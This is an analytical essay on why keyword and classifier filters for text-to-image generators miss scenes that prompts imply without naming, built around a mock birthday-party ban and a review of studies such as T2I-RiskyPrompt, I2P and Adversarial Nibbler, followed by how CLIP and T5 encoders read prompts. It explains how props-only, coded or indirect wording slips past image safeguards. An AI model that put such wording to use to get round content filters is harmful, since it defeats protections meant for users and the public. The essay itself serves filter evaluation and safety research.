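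If a company listed combinations instead, twenty typical props of a birthday party would give it 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and somebody would have to decide which of these suggest a party. A rule that blocked "cake" with "candle" would also block a picture of a café table. Requiring "presents" as well would allow the café picture, but it would miss the prompt about the girl blowing out candles among children in paper hats, which doesn't mention presents.

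Fillmore described a more modest extension. FrameNet mostly ignores the names of things, and he hoped to record the frames in which each name typically appears, using the verbs that take it as a direct object. For "candle", those verbs might include "light" and "blow out". That would tell a program more about candles, but it wouldn't be enough to identify the scene, because people also light candles in churches and blow them out at bedtime.

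### A birthday test with eight prompts

The stand-in ban on birthday parties shows the difference. Four of the eight prompts in the table below depict a party. The filter starts with only "birthday" on its list, then adds "sweet sixteen" (an American name for a sixteenth-birthday party) and "cake".

| Prompt | Birthday party? | List: birthday | List: birthday, sweet sixteen | List: birthday, sweet sixteen, cake |
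|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children playing at a birthday party in a garden | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Friends singing to a boy at his fifth birthday | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Teenagers dancing at a sweet sixteen | Yes | Passed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Julia will open her presents after blowing out the candles and eating some cake | Yes | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| A rack of birthday cards in a shop | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
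| A slice of cake beside a lit candle in a café | No | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| A lighthouse in a storm | No | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| A red bicycle leaning against a wall | No | Passed | Passed | Passed |

With "birthday" alone, the filter catches two of the four parties and wrongly blocks one of the four other prompts. The sweet sixteen is a same-frame miss. Nobody can understand the phrase in this sense without knowing about birthdays, so it evokes the frame, and a good dictionary of the frame would include it. With "sweet sixteen" added, the filter catches three of the four parties and wrongly blocks no more of these prompts than before.

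The filter misses the Julia sentence because it mentions only props. Adding "cake" to the keyword list catches it but also blocks the café table prompt. The filter then catches all four party prompts and wrongly blocks two of the other four.

The keyword "presents" seems better than "cake" only because there are just eight prompts. It catches the Julia sentence and spares the café, but in ordinary use it would block pictures of Christmas morning, and it would still miss the girl with the candles. Listing the whole phrase "blowing out the candles" would also catch Julia but miss the girl, because her prompt has "blows" instead of "blowing".

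Because the prompts are invented, the scores don't estimate how often a real filter fails. They also don't cover linked-frame or omitted-element misses. The test shows only that a dictionary of the frame can easily fix one of the two kinds of miss tested, and that adding more words to the filter to fix the other also blocks harmless pictures.

### Why the same list blocks harmless prompts

Some wrongful blocks happen because a keyword list contains written forms, not lexical units. FrameNet puts "adhere" in one frame for following rules and in another for sticking to things. In a 2014 blog post about Fillmore's work, Angus Grieve-Smith discusses a bar sign with the word "screwdriver", which can mean a hand tool or a drink of vodka and orange juice. A service that banned alcohol and listed "screwdriver" would also block a prompt for a screwdriver on a carpenter's bench.

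"Sweet sixteen" has the same problem. It also refers to the round of sixteen in the American college basketball tournament, so the filter that caught the dancing teenagers would also block a prompt for a Sweet Sixteen basketball game. The eight prompts happen not to include one.

Everyday words are especially risky to list. Baker points out that words people use more often tend to have more meanings. A company would need to list these common words to stop indirect descriptions, so each attempt to catch more scenes is likely to match more unrelated meanings too.

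But ambiguity can't explain the rack of birthday cards. "Birthday" has its ordinary meaning there, and it evokes the birthday frame, since a reader has to know about birthdays to understand what the cards are for. The picture still shows a shop. Even a filter that identified every lexical unit correctly would block this prompt if it acted on the presence of "birthday". Similarly, the name in the prompt for Caesar and his cat refers to the right man, but the picture doesn't show him being stabbed.

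Negation causes the same difficulty. "A quiet office with no birthday decorations" evokes the frame but rules part of it out. Baker lists negation and conditional sentences among FrameNet's limitations. For example, the database includes "never" as a word about frequency but doesn't mark it as negative. To avoid these wrongful blocks, a filter has to identify both which frame a word evokes and how that frame fits into the rest of the prompt.

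A list based on frames could even wrongly block additional prompts, because many frames contain opposites. FrameNet's frame for following rules includes "obey", "comply" and "observant" alongside "violate", "flout" and "lawless", because all of these words describe conduct in relation to a rule. A company that listed every word in the frame to stop pictures of people breaking rules would also stop pictures of people obeying them.

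### Would another theory do better?

The simplest alternative explanation is that the filter misses a scene because the user chose a synonym for a blocked word, in which case a thesaurus would fix the problem. This fully explains some same-frame misses. Synonyms are also better than frames at avoiding wrongful blocks, because a list of synonyms for "violate" wouldn't contain "obey", which belongs to the same frame.

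However, Erk's data suggest that synonymy covers only a small part of how people reword things. The researchers collected replacements for more than 15,000 words and looked up how each was related to the original in WordNet, a database organised around relations such as synonymy. Only 12.5% of verb replacements and 7.7% of noun replacements were synonyms. Another 27% of verb replacements and 24% of noun replacements were broader or narrower terms. Most of the rest, 60.7% for verbs and 66.5% for nouns, were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original word.

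Frames account for part of that remainder. WordNet doesn't connect "keep" with "possess", for instance, but FrameNet does, because its frame for retaining things inherits from its frame for possession. Other replacements, like the prisoners and underlings, depended on the sentence. The participants were trying to preserve the meaning of a sentence, not to avoid a list of banned words, so the percentages don't measure shares of a filter's misses. They do show that even careful paraphrasers, replacing one word at a time, often go beyond synonyms.

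Similarity of use is a stronger rival to frame semantics. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to be related in meaning, and a computer can learn embeddings from those contexts without a hand-made dictionary. "Candle", "cake" and "presents" might end up fairly close to "birthday". A score for the whole prompt could then add up weak hints that a word list misses. Similarity therefore has an advantage over FrameNet with prompts that name only props, and it can also cover slang and object names that linguists have not yet described.

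Similarity doesn't capture how the things in a prompt are related. The café table, with its cake and candle, is similar to a birthday party, but nobody is celebrating. Opposites are often similar by this measure too, because people use them in the same contexts. Some databases of general knowledge are vague in the same way. ConceptNet's *Relations*, part of the documentation for one such database, lists 34 types of link between terms. The most general, "RelatedTo", means only that two terms have some positive relationship, the nature of which can't be determined from the data. A filter couldn't use such a link between "candle" and "birthday" to work out the candle's role in the scene.

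*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper on preventing forbidden pictures, proposes comparing a prompt with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts, arguing that comparing it with one forbidden concept at a time isn't enough. This might help with the café table, which is fairly close to a birthday party but should be closer still to coffee and pastries. The method still relies on similarity, so it is a better way to separate prompts but doesn't explain why a reader sees a party in one of them.

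The philosopher Paul Grice explained unstated meaning by what hearers assume about the speaker. In his theory of implicature, they assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant, and they use this to work out what the speaker must have meant. Someone who mentions presents, candles and cake together presumably has a reason for doing so. This explains better than frame semantics why a reader looks for a single situation behind the details. It also explains why the reader can easily drop the idea of a birthday when the next sentence mentions Christmas Eve and a power cut, since Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature.

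But the reasoning Grice described requires background knowledge. A hearer who has never come across birthday candles could assume that the speaker was perfectly helpful and still not infer that there was a party. The inference also doesn't always need a speaker. Someone who walked into an empty room and saw a cake with nine candles next to a pile of presents would probably think of a birthday. Knowledge of the situation seems to explain most of the inference in both cases.

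General reasoning and general facts about meaning don't seem to be enough to explain which elements can be omitted. Chaves, Kay and Michaelis (2025), in *Unrealized Arguments and the Grammar of Context*, conclude that neither semantic factors, such as the type of event a verb describes, nor pragmatic ones, such as how prominent the missing thing is in the conversation, accurately predict which words allow an omission. That favours recording for each word whether it allows one, as FrameNet does with "eat" and "devour". The frame alone doesn't predict the omission either, since the two verbs differ in this even though both describe someone consuming food.

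The scripts of Roger Schank and Robert Abelson come closest to supplying what is missing. A birthday script would include the candles, the cake and the presents in their usual order, and no word in the text would have to name the occasion. That is an advantage over a dictionary of words and their frames when a prompt mentions only props. Scripts are not clearly a rival to frame semantics, because Fillmore counted them as frames, though he wrote that his particular concern was with frames clearly linked to words or constructions. The birthday script is a frame in his broad sense, but no word in the Julia sentence is clearly linked to it.

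Scripts do not explain how a reader selects the right one. Marvin Minsky discussed this problem in *Understanding Words*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, with a story in which Mary is invited to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. Most readers conclude that the kite is a birthday present and that Mary and Jack are children, though the story mentions neither a birthday nor a gift. In the next section, *Understanding Stories*, Minsky proposed that each phrase activates frames in the reader's mind or fills slots in frames already active. "Party" activates a frame with a slot for a present, and the kite fills it.

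In Mary's story, the word "party" starts the process, as the headline would in Fillmore's accident report. The Julia sentence has no such word. Minsky's idea could be extended to cover it if presents, candles and cake each activated several frames and only the birthday frame fit them all. This is a plausible account of invoking, and it agrees with Erk's suggestion that words work in combination. But to predict which props-only prompts will lead readers to a scene, it would need to specify how strongly each detail activates each frame and how much activation is enough.

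*Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting past image filters, cites frame semantics as an inspiration, but it links terms by general association rather than by membership of one frame. Its results are evidence that filters miss indirect wording. Accounts based on synonymy, similarity or scripts would also predict this, so the results give no particular support to Fillmore's theory.

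## How often do filters miss scenes that a prompt does not name?

Nobody has directly measured how often filters miss scenes that a prompt does not name. In the closest large test, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a keyword filter on *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a collection of 6,432 prompts for forbidden pictures. The filter missed about 7% of the prompts, but most prompts in the collection describe the forbidden content explicitly. Miss rates are much higher on smaller collections of indirect prompts. People built some of those collections by looking for filter failures, so they don't show how often a filter fails in ordinary use either.

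### A keyword filter on 6,432 prompts

Zhang and colleagues read the usage rules of seven image services and technology companies and divided forbidden pictures into 14 categories, including explicit pornography, theft, illegal trade and company logos. To make the filter, they had a language model pick out the key words in each prompt. For most categories, the filter uses the 20 or so most frequent key words. For politicians, logos and cartoon characters, it uses every name in the prompts, with 440 terms for logos alone.

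The filter caught 92.9% of the prompts, averaged over the categories. It caught 97.9% of the prompts for explicit pornography, 97.7% for illegal trade and 92.4% for theft. These differences are smaller than one would expect from a word list, since a few words name pornography, while theft and illegal trade depend on who is doing what with whose property.

The words on the lists may explain why. The list for illegal trade includes "buyer", "seller", "money" and "exchange", which are close to the roles in Fillmore's commercial transaction and fit a legal sale just as well. The one for theft includes "store", "cash" and "taking". A service that used these lists would refuse a picture of someone paying cash for groceries. The lists catch crimes the way listing "cake" caught the Julia sentence. Zhang and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts, which would show how often the lists wrongly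 block them.

The lowest catch rate, 69.2%, was for "other illegal content". This category includes poaching, hacking, counterfeiting and more. The most common reason annotators gave for calling a picture in this category risky applied to less than 8% of its pictures. A short keyword list would therefore miss many of these prompts even if every prompt named its crime.

All these rates make the filter look better than it is, because the team took the listed words from the same prompts it then tested. When the team applied five published attack techniques to a sample of 700 prompts, the share that passed the keyword filter and produced a risky picture rose from 2% to between 10% and 64%, depending on the technique.

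### How other filters compared

The team also tested four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, first separately and then together. The filters were the keyword filter, a prompt classifier for "not safe for work" (NSFW) text, an image checker for NSFW pictures, and Q16, an image checker for a wider range of offensive content. The generator made two pictures from each prompt, and the team counted the prompt as risky if either picture showed the forbidden content. The table gives the share of these risky prompts that each filter stopped, calculated from the paper's figures with and without the filter.

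| Category | Keyword filter | Prompt classifier | NSFW image checker | Q16 image checker | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98% | 99% | 82% | 15% | 100% |
| Drug crimes | 99% | 96% | 2% | 67% | 99% |
| Theft | 93% | 88% | 6% | 64% | 99% |
| Illegal trade | 96% | 55% | 7% | 12% | 98% |
| Other illegal content | 56% | 56% | 2% | 28% | 82% |
| Company logos | 97% | 15% | 0% | 2% | 97% |

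The prompt classifier's results seem to depend at least as much on what it was trained to find as on whether the prompt names the scene. It stopped 88% of the thefts but only 15% of the logos, even though a logo prompt typically names the company. A failure to understand relations between people and objects may therefore not explain its drop from 99% on pornography to 55% on illegal trade. The NSFW image checker shows the effect of training more clearly, since it caught almost nothing except pornography.

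Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The reported average share of prompts that were still risky with the prompt classifier on is 17.0%, but the 14 category figures average 24.7%. In one table, the keyword list matches 99.8% of the prompts about politicians, but in another, 17.8% of those prompts still produce risky pictures with the keyword filter on. Both figures can't be true of the same list, so the team may have used two versions. For pornography and the illegal activities, the two tables are compatible to within half a percentage point.

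### What the generators drew

Without a filter, the share of prompts that produced a risky picture ranged from 77.4% to 92.3% across eight open generators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger generators are better at scenes that depend on how objects relate to each other, such as thefts. The figures for theft fit this, with 72.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weakest of the eight, and 95.5% for HiDream, the strongest. The figures for illegal trade don't, since PixArt, the second weakest, drew it for 88.7% of the prompts and Janus-Pro, the second strongest, for only 54.9%. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest overall share, but the team had used it to select the prompts, which gave it an advantage. HiDream, which played no part in the selection, still reached 90.3% overall.

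To count risky pictures on this scale, the team used a small model that reads both images and text. They gave the model the risky details that human annotators had noted for each prompt and asked whether the picture contained them. The model recognised 91.8% of the risky pictures. When given only a general definition of the category, it recognised 71.0% overall and 2.4% of the pictures of illegal trade. The model apparently needed specific details, such as a secretive handover, to recognise an illegal sale.

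The 91.8% covers only pictures that really were risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Without a false-alarm rate, it is hard to tell whether the shares for the eight generators are too high. An image service couldn't use this method as a filter, because it relies on notes that people have already made about each prompt.

### Why the collection favours named scenes

The team began with 12,251 prompts, some from older collections and some written by a language model. It then instructed a language model to rewrite them to emphasise the risk category and avoid symbolic descriptions. After removing near-duplicates, the team ran the prompts through the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and people discarded prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content.

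A prompt that only implies its scene would probably become more explicit when rewritten, or drop out if the generators drew only the props. Such prompts are probably scarce in the resulting collection, where one keyword catches about 90% of the prompts for bloody pictures and another catches about 90% of those for drug crimes.

Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that prompts in earlier collections often produce risky pictures through vague wording and chance, which makes them a poor test of a generator's safety. That is a fair point about generators, but the vaguely worded prompts are worth keeping for a study of unnamed scenes.

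### Prompts from real users

One of those earlier collections is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). It contains 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a website that collects users' Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts. The researchers searched the site with 26 words and phrases for seven kinds of content, including violence and illegal activity. Lexica compares the search term with the pictures, so it can return a prompt that doesn't contain the term. I2P is therefore a more natural place to look for unnamed scenes.

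Perspective API, a tool for rating abusive online comments, scored only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but automatic checks judged 39% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from them inappropriate. Those checks wrongly flag perhaps 9% of harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that suppressing "bad" words does not reliably prevent inappropriate pictures.

They are probably right, but the 1.5% measures what Perspective flags, not what a keyword filter would catch. Perspective checks for things like insults, profanity and threats. A polite request for a picture of a bank robbery contains none of these, but a keyword filter with "robbery" on its list would still block it. I2P shows that a prompt can ask for a forbidden picture without abusive language, which is a weaker claim than saying it can do so without forbidden words.

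### A contest to find safe-looking prompts

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) collected indirect prompts through a public contest in 2023. Players had to find prompts that looked safe but led to unsafe pictures. The site sent each prompt to DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. A player who got a harmful picture could submit it with a note on how the prompt had worked and a rewritten prompt that described the harm openly. In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs, more than a third of them from one player.

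Five trained raters then judged each pair, and by majority vote they rated 731 of the prompts unsafe. Five prompt classifiers used together missed 504 of these, or 69%. Perspective flagged only 0.26% of all the prompts. A stricter open classifier caught 61% of the unsafe prompts, but it also flagged 48% of the safe ones.

The catch rate depended heavily on how a prompt conveyed the harm. The five classifiers caught 55.3% of the unsafe prompts that used sensitive terms, such as the names of religious or ethnic groups, 34.2% of those that relied on visual resemblance, and 8.8% of those that used coded language. Coded language is closer to evoking than to invoking, because a reader who knows the code understands the meaning from the word alone. A longer keyword list could, in principle, catch much of it.

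Players could also choose the label "unsafe combination of safe concepts", the one closest to a props-only miss, and did so for 164 pairs. At least one rater applied the label to 47 pairs, but two or more raters applied it to only nine, and three or more to only one. Even trained raters rarely agreed that a prompt was unsafe because it combined safe concepts. The classifiers caught a quarter of the unsafe prompts among the nine pairs, but the sample is too small for that figure to be reliable.

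The raters also saw the picture next to the prompt when they judged the wording, which makes an unnamed scene easier to recognize. For example, someone who has just looked at a picture of a birthday party will more easily see one in a sentence about cake and candles. Some of the 731 prompts may have seemed unsafe only because of what the generator had drawn.

Players submitted only the failures they found, so the 69% does not measure how often filters miss such scenes in everyday use. After four rounds, the contest had collected 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them distinct, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). People still disagree about what counts as a failure. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that the player and the five raters agreed or nearly agreed that the result was unsafe in only about half of the pairs.

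### Newer generators, newer tests

A prompt that gets past a filter does little harm if the generator can't make sense of it. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five generators built on language models, all with their external filters off. On 50 prompts with complicated wording, the Stable Diffusion models produced garbled pictures or pictures of text 80% and 66% of the time, while the other five did so at most 4.5% of the time. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time, and the others between 30% and 61%. Tests on older generators may therefore have made indirect prompts look less harmful than they now are.

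*From Explicit-to-Implicit* (2026) found that as prompts included more of an event's roles, people's harm ratings for the pictures rose from 1.49 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, while text checks still passed about nine in ten prompts.

Harmful combinations are also hard to catch in images. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested moderation tools on sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. Four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. Large general-purpose models did better, with GPT-5.4 catching 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. Gemini also passed 90% of the harmless sets, so it wasn't simply flagging everything.

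Current image services still seem to respond more to a request's wording than to the picture's content. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of image-editing systems, Gemini carried out about 13% of harmful instructions whether the original picture was safe or unsafe. When the instruction was neutral, the share of edits that Gemini and GPT allowed was only 13 to 16 percentage points lower for unsafe pictures than for safe ones.

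Filters can miss harmful requests even when the wording is plain. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for pictures that do harm through their use, such as forged records, and reviewers checked that each request had a clear harmful purpose. Eleven current generators refused an average of 2.45% of them. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) turned news captions into deliberately explicit prompts, and automatic image moderation still missed many of the resulting harmful pictures. A high miss rate on indirect prompts therefore means little unless the same filter has also been tested on direct prompts for the same scenes.

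### A test that would answer the question

No dataset described here labels whether a prompt's words evoke its scene or leave the reader to invoke it. The test set for Latent Guard, a prompt classifier, does separate prompts that name a forbidden concept from prompts that use a synonym. Researchers could compare each original prompt in *Adversarial Nibbler* with its rewritten version to see what the original left unsaid, but the comparison wouldn't show whether a word in the original already implied it.

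Without such labels, an overall miss rate is hard to interpret, because it depends on the mix of prompts. Let *k* stand for a kind of prompt, either one that names the scene outright or one that describes it in a way that leads to one of the four kinds of miss. If *q*(*k*) is the share of forbidden requests that are of kind *k*, and *m*(*k*) is the filter's miss rate on that kind, the overall miss rate is:

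*M* = Σ *q*(*k*) × *m*(*k*), summed over all kinds *k*

Suppose a filter misses 2% of the forbidden prompts that name a scene and 90% of those that mention only props (both numbers are invented). If one forbidden prompt in 20 mentions only props, the filter misses 6.4% overall. If half of them do, the same filter misses 46%. A figure like the 7% in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* could therefore come from a good filter or from a collection with few indirect prompts.

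An adequate test would measure each *m*(*k*) separately. For the birthday ban, researchers would describe the same party in several ways: by name, as a sweet sixteen, through its aftermath, and through its props alone. They would pair each version with a harmless prompt that used as many of the same words as possible, such as the one with the cake and candle on the café table. Zhu and colleagues did something similar for image detectors, with 200 harmless pictures in the same formats as the harmful ones.

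Readers who had seen only the prompt would then write down what they pictured. If most of them described a birthday party, the prompt would count as describing one, regardless of what the generator later drew. The readers should come from several countries, since what people infer depends partly on their culture.

The researchers could separate evoking from invoking by adding a sentence that gives the scene a different explanation, as the Christmas Eve sentence did for Julia, and asking readers whether anything no longer fits. Most readers should object if the words evoked the party, but few should if they had invoked it themselves. Some phrases would fall in between, and the share of readers who objected would show how strongly each phrase is tied to the frame.

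A second group would judge the pictures without seeing the prompts. Their judgments would help separate forbidden scenes that readers found in the words from those that the generator added. The *Adversarial Nibbler* ratings can't be used to make this distinction. The keyword list would have to come from a separate set of prompts. To estimate a miss rate to within five percentage points, the researchers would need about 400 prompts of each kind, and a similar number of matched harmless prompts to measure how often the filter wrongly blocks them.

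The shares *q*(*k*) are harder to get, because prompts written for a test can't show how often people write each kind. Estimating the shares requires a random sample of what users type, including requests the filter refused. Lexica collects prompts that produced a picture, so a refused request would never appear there. The companies that run image services are the ones that could keep those records.

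## How do the text encoders of image generators read a prompt?

More than a decade before today's image generators, the text-to-picture system WordsEye drew pictures from frames. Its lexicon was based partly on FrameNet, and its designers had to choose the details that a frame doesn't specify. Current generators have no such lexicon. They turn a prompt into vectors, and researchers need experiments to find out how much of the described situation the vectors preserve.

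### Drawing from frames

In *Frame Semantics in Text-to-Scene Generation*, Coyne, Rambow and colleagues describe how WordsEye turned a sentence into a scene. The program parsed the sentence to find which words depended on which, and worked out what the pronouns referred to. It then matched the words to meanings and roles, converted these into spatial relations, added defaults such as placing objects on the ground, and rendered the scene.

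One of their examples is "The truck chased the soldier down the road". "Chased" evokes a frame for two things moving in relation to each other, and the grammar shows that the truck is chasing and the soldier is fleeing. A graphical template, which the designers called a *vignette*, then puts both on the road, with the truck behind and the soldier in a running pose. If the soldier were chasing the truck, the two would swap roles and therefore places.

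A frame and its roles are often not enough to picture a scene. Coyne, Bauer and Rambow show this in *VigNet* with the sentences "John is washing an apple" and "John is washing the floor". Both have a washer and a thing washed, but John stands at a sink in the first picture and kneels with a sponge in the second, and the water comes from different places. The sink can't be inferred from general knowledge of washing and apples.

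VigNet, the lexicon they built for WordsEye, therefore extended FrameNet with more specific frames. The frame for washing small fruit adds a sink as a role. It places the washer in front of the sink, facing it and holding the fruit. Washing a floor has two vignettes, one with a sponge and one with a mop, and the sentence about John fits both.

Writing a vignette for every pairing of verb and object would have been far too much work, so the designers planned general vignettes, such as one for using any tool on any object. The program would choose the most specific one that fitted. The designers also recorded where activities usually take place, so that the program could set a scene of someone washing food in a kitchen.

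By 2012 they had chosen about 1,000 verbs to describe in this way, according to *Annotation Tools and Knowledge Representation for a Text-To-Scene System* (Coyne, Klapheke and colleagues, 2012). Users still had to write stilted descriptions. The text for one picture in the online gallery puts a clown "2 feet to the right of santa claus".

Given the sentence about Julia, her presents and her cake, WordsEye could have drawn Julia eating if it had the right vignettes, but no word in the sentence would have retrieved a vignette for a birthday party. Someone could have added a rule that candles on a cake suggest a birthday party, just as the designers linked washing food to kitchens. Without such a rule, the program could use frames that words evoke but could not invoke a frame from a combination of props.

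### From words to vectors

Before the text encoder of a diffusion model reads a prompt, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokenizer might split "candlelit" into "candle" and "lit". The encoder, which contains no list of frames or roles, starts with a learned vector for each token. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so "party" starts out the same in "birthday party" and "political party", just as a keyword list treats it the same in both.

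The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, write each step as:

**h**ˡ⁺¹ = *F*ₗ(**h**ˡ)

Here **h**ˡ is the list of token vectors that enters layer *l*, and *F*ₗ is that layer's calculation. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens, so "party" ends up with a different vector in each of the two phrases. The result is one *contextual* vector for every token.

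Encoders differ in which other tokens can affect a token's vector. In T5, a language model from Google that many image generators use, tokens on both sides can affect it. In most large language models, only the tokens before it can. Julia's presents come before the candles and the cake in her sentence, so in such a model the vector for "presents" can't reflect either of them, while the vector for "cake", the last word, can reflect the whole sentence.

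### From vectors to the picture

The diffusion model consults the token vectors each time it removes some noise. In the classic design it does this by *cross-attention*, a calculation that lets every region of the unfinished picture draw on every token:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Each region of the picture has a *query*, a vector representing the kind of information the region needs. Each token has a *key*, which the model compares with the query, and a *value*, which holds the information the token contributes. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a query. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.

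Suppose that one region has the query (2, 0, 2, 0), so that *d* is 4, and that the prompt has only three tokens. All the numbers here are invented:

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| girl | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| blows | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| candles | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |

To get the weights, softmax raises *e* to the power of each number in the fourth column, which gives 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and divides each result by their total. The region then receives the weighted sum of the values:

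0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (0, 1) = (0.33, 0.76)

"Candles" contributes most, so this region will probably become part of a candle. A real model uses much longer vectors and runs many such calculations side by side.

Nothing in the table marks the girl as the one who blows. The order of the rows doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order. For the picture to show who does what to whom, the contextual vectors must already contain that information when they leave the encoder.

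*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that many newer generators put text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and let them interact. Single-stream models use the same learned weights for both kinds of token, while dual-stream models use separate weights for each. These designs have no slot for a frame or a role either.

### What CLIP preserves

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. During training, CLIP turns each picture and each caption in a batch into a single vector, then calculates how similar every picture is to every caption. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the other pairs.

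To test what this training leaves out, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, showed CLIP pictures with two captions that used the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Across almost 24,000 such pairs, CLIP preferred the right caption 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It scored 62% on pairs that swapped adjectives, such as a crouched cat by an open door and an open cat by a crouched door.

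In another test, CLIP had to pick the original caption from five versions, four of them with the words rearranged. It was right 46% of the time on one collection of pictures and 59% on another, compared with 20% for guessing. CLIP was therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, but it often chose a rearranged caption over the original.

The researchers blame the training task. Few captions in a batch contain the same words in a different arrangement, so a model can find the right one by recognising which things the picture shows. To check this, they shuffled all the words in every caption of a standard matching test with 5,000 pictures. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34% of the pictures, compared with 50% before shuffling. The researchers describe losses like this as marginal, which seems to understate a drop of about a third, but the result does show that CLIP can match many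 pictures to captions without grammar.

Further training with rearranged captions as wrong answers raised CLIP's score on relations from 63% to 81%, and its two word-order scores to 86% and 91%. CLIP's architecture can evidently represent more about word order than its original training required.

Negation is harder for CLIP. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had several versions of CLIP choose which of four descriptions matched a picture. The descriptions differed in what they affirmed or denied. The best score on any picture collection was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger versions did no better.

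On one collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer described what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it described what was not in the picture. A score so far below chance makes sense if the model largely ignores "not". For a picture with a dog and no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is true, but a model that ignores "not" will choose "This image does not include a dog", because there is a dog.

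Training on millions of captions containing negation improved accuracy, though the paper puts the gain at 28% in its abstract and 40% in its introduction. *NegVQA* (2025) reports that 20 models that answer questions about pictures also had serious trouble with negation, so the weakness isn't confined to CLIP.

An encoder like this would probably give "a quiet office with no birthday decorations" a vector close to the one for an office full of balloons. A keyword filter that lists "birthday" would similarly match the prompt despite the "no".

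These experiments test how well CLIP matches captions to images, but image generators use CLIP differently. The tests reduce each caption to one vector and compare it with a vector from CLIP's image encoder, so either encoder could cause a wrong match. Stable Diffusion uses the separate vectors of all the tokens, which may hold details that the single vector loses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that CLIP's weakness explains why generators built on it draw relations badly.

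### Encoders trained on language

T5 learned by filling in missing stretches of text, and large language models learn by predicting the next token. Neither task involves pictures, but both are hard to do well without grammar. To complete "The horse is eating the ...", for instance, a model has to use the fact that the horse is the one eating.

Toker and colleagues compared T5 with CLIP by generating images from the vectors in each encoder's earlier layers. Normally, a generator receives the vectors from the last layer. They used the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd, which has a T5 encoder. People and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then judged what the images showed.

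With DeepFloyd, a single object appeared between layers 4 and 16 of 25, an object in the right colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects in their right colours between layers 20 and 24. For "A cake on a cloud", the vectors from layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud. At layer 20 the clouds had become frosting, and the cake was on the cloud only at the last layer. The researchers call the early layers a "bag of concepts" because they represent the things in the prompt without the relations between them.

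The two encoders also differed in which of two nouns appeared first. In "a cake on a cloud", the phrase "on a cloud" depends on "cake", so "cake" is the grammatically higher noun. With T5, the higher noun appeared first in about 51% of prompts and the lower one in about 35%, regardless of their order in the sentence. In the remaining prompts, they appeared together. With CLIP, the noun that came first in the sentence tended to appear first. When that noun was the higher one, it appeared first in 58% of prompts and the other noun did in 24%. When it was the lower one, the figures were 55% and 28%.

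This is some evidence that T5 relies on grammar where CLIP relies on word order, although the researchers used only 40 prompts for each comparison. The layer-by-layer results are harder to interpret. The generator learned to use vectors from the last layer, so an earlier layer might contain a relation in a form the generator can't use. The main analysis also covers only prompts whose finished pictures matched them, so it shows how a relation develops when the encoder succeeds but not how often the encoder succeeds.

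Since then, many developers have switched to large language models. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains why Alibaba's image generator uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures. That model had already been trained to align language with images, was still about as good at language as a text-only model, and would let users supply a picture to edit.

### Do language models know FrameNet's frames?

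If the encoder is a language model, its knowledge of frames could in principle influence the picture. Chundru, Poddar and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, sentences with one word marked and asked it to choose that word's frame from a list. For "served" in "Pleasant Run served 346 children", the candidates include a frame for helping people and one for how many people a dish feeds. With a few examples to follow, the model chose FrameNet's answer 83.5% of the time. After further training on FrameNet's sentences, it reached 91.9%, close to the 92.6% of the best specialised system.

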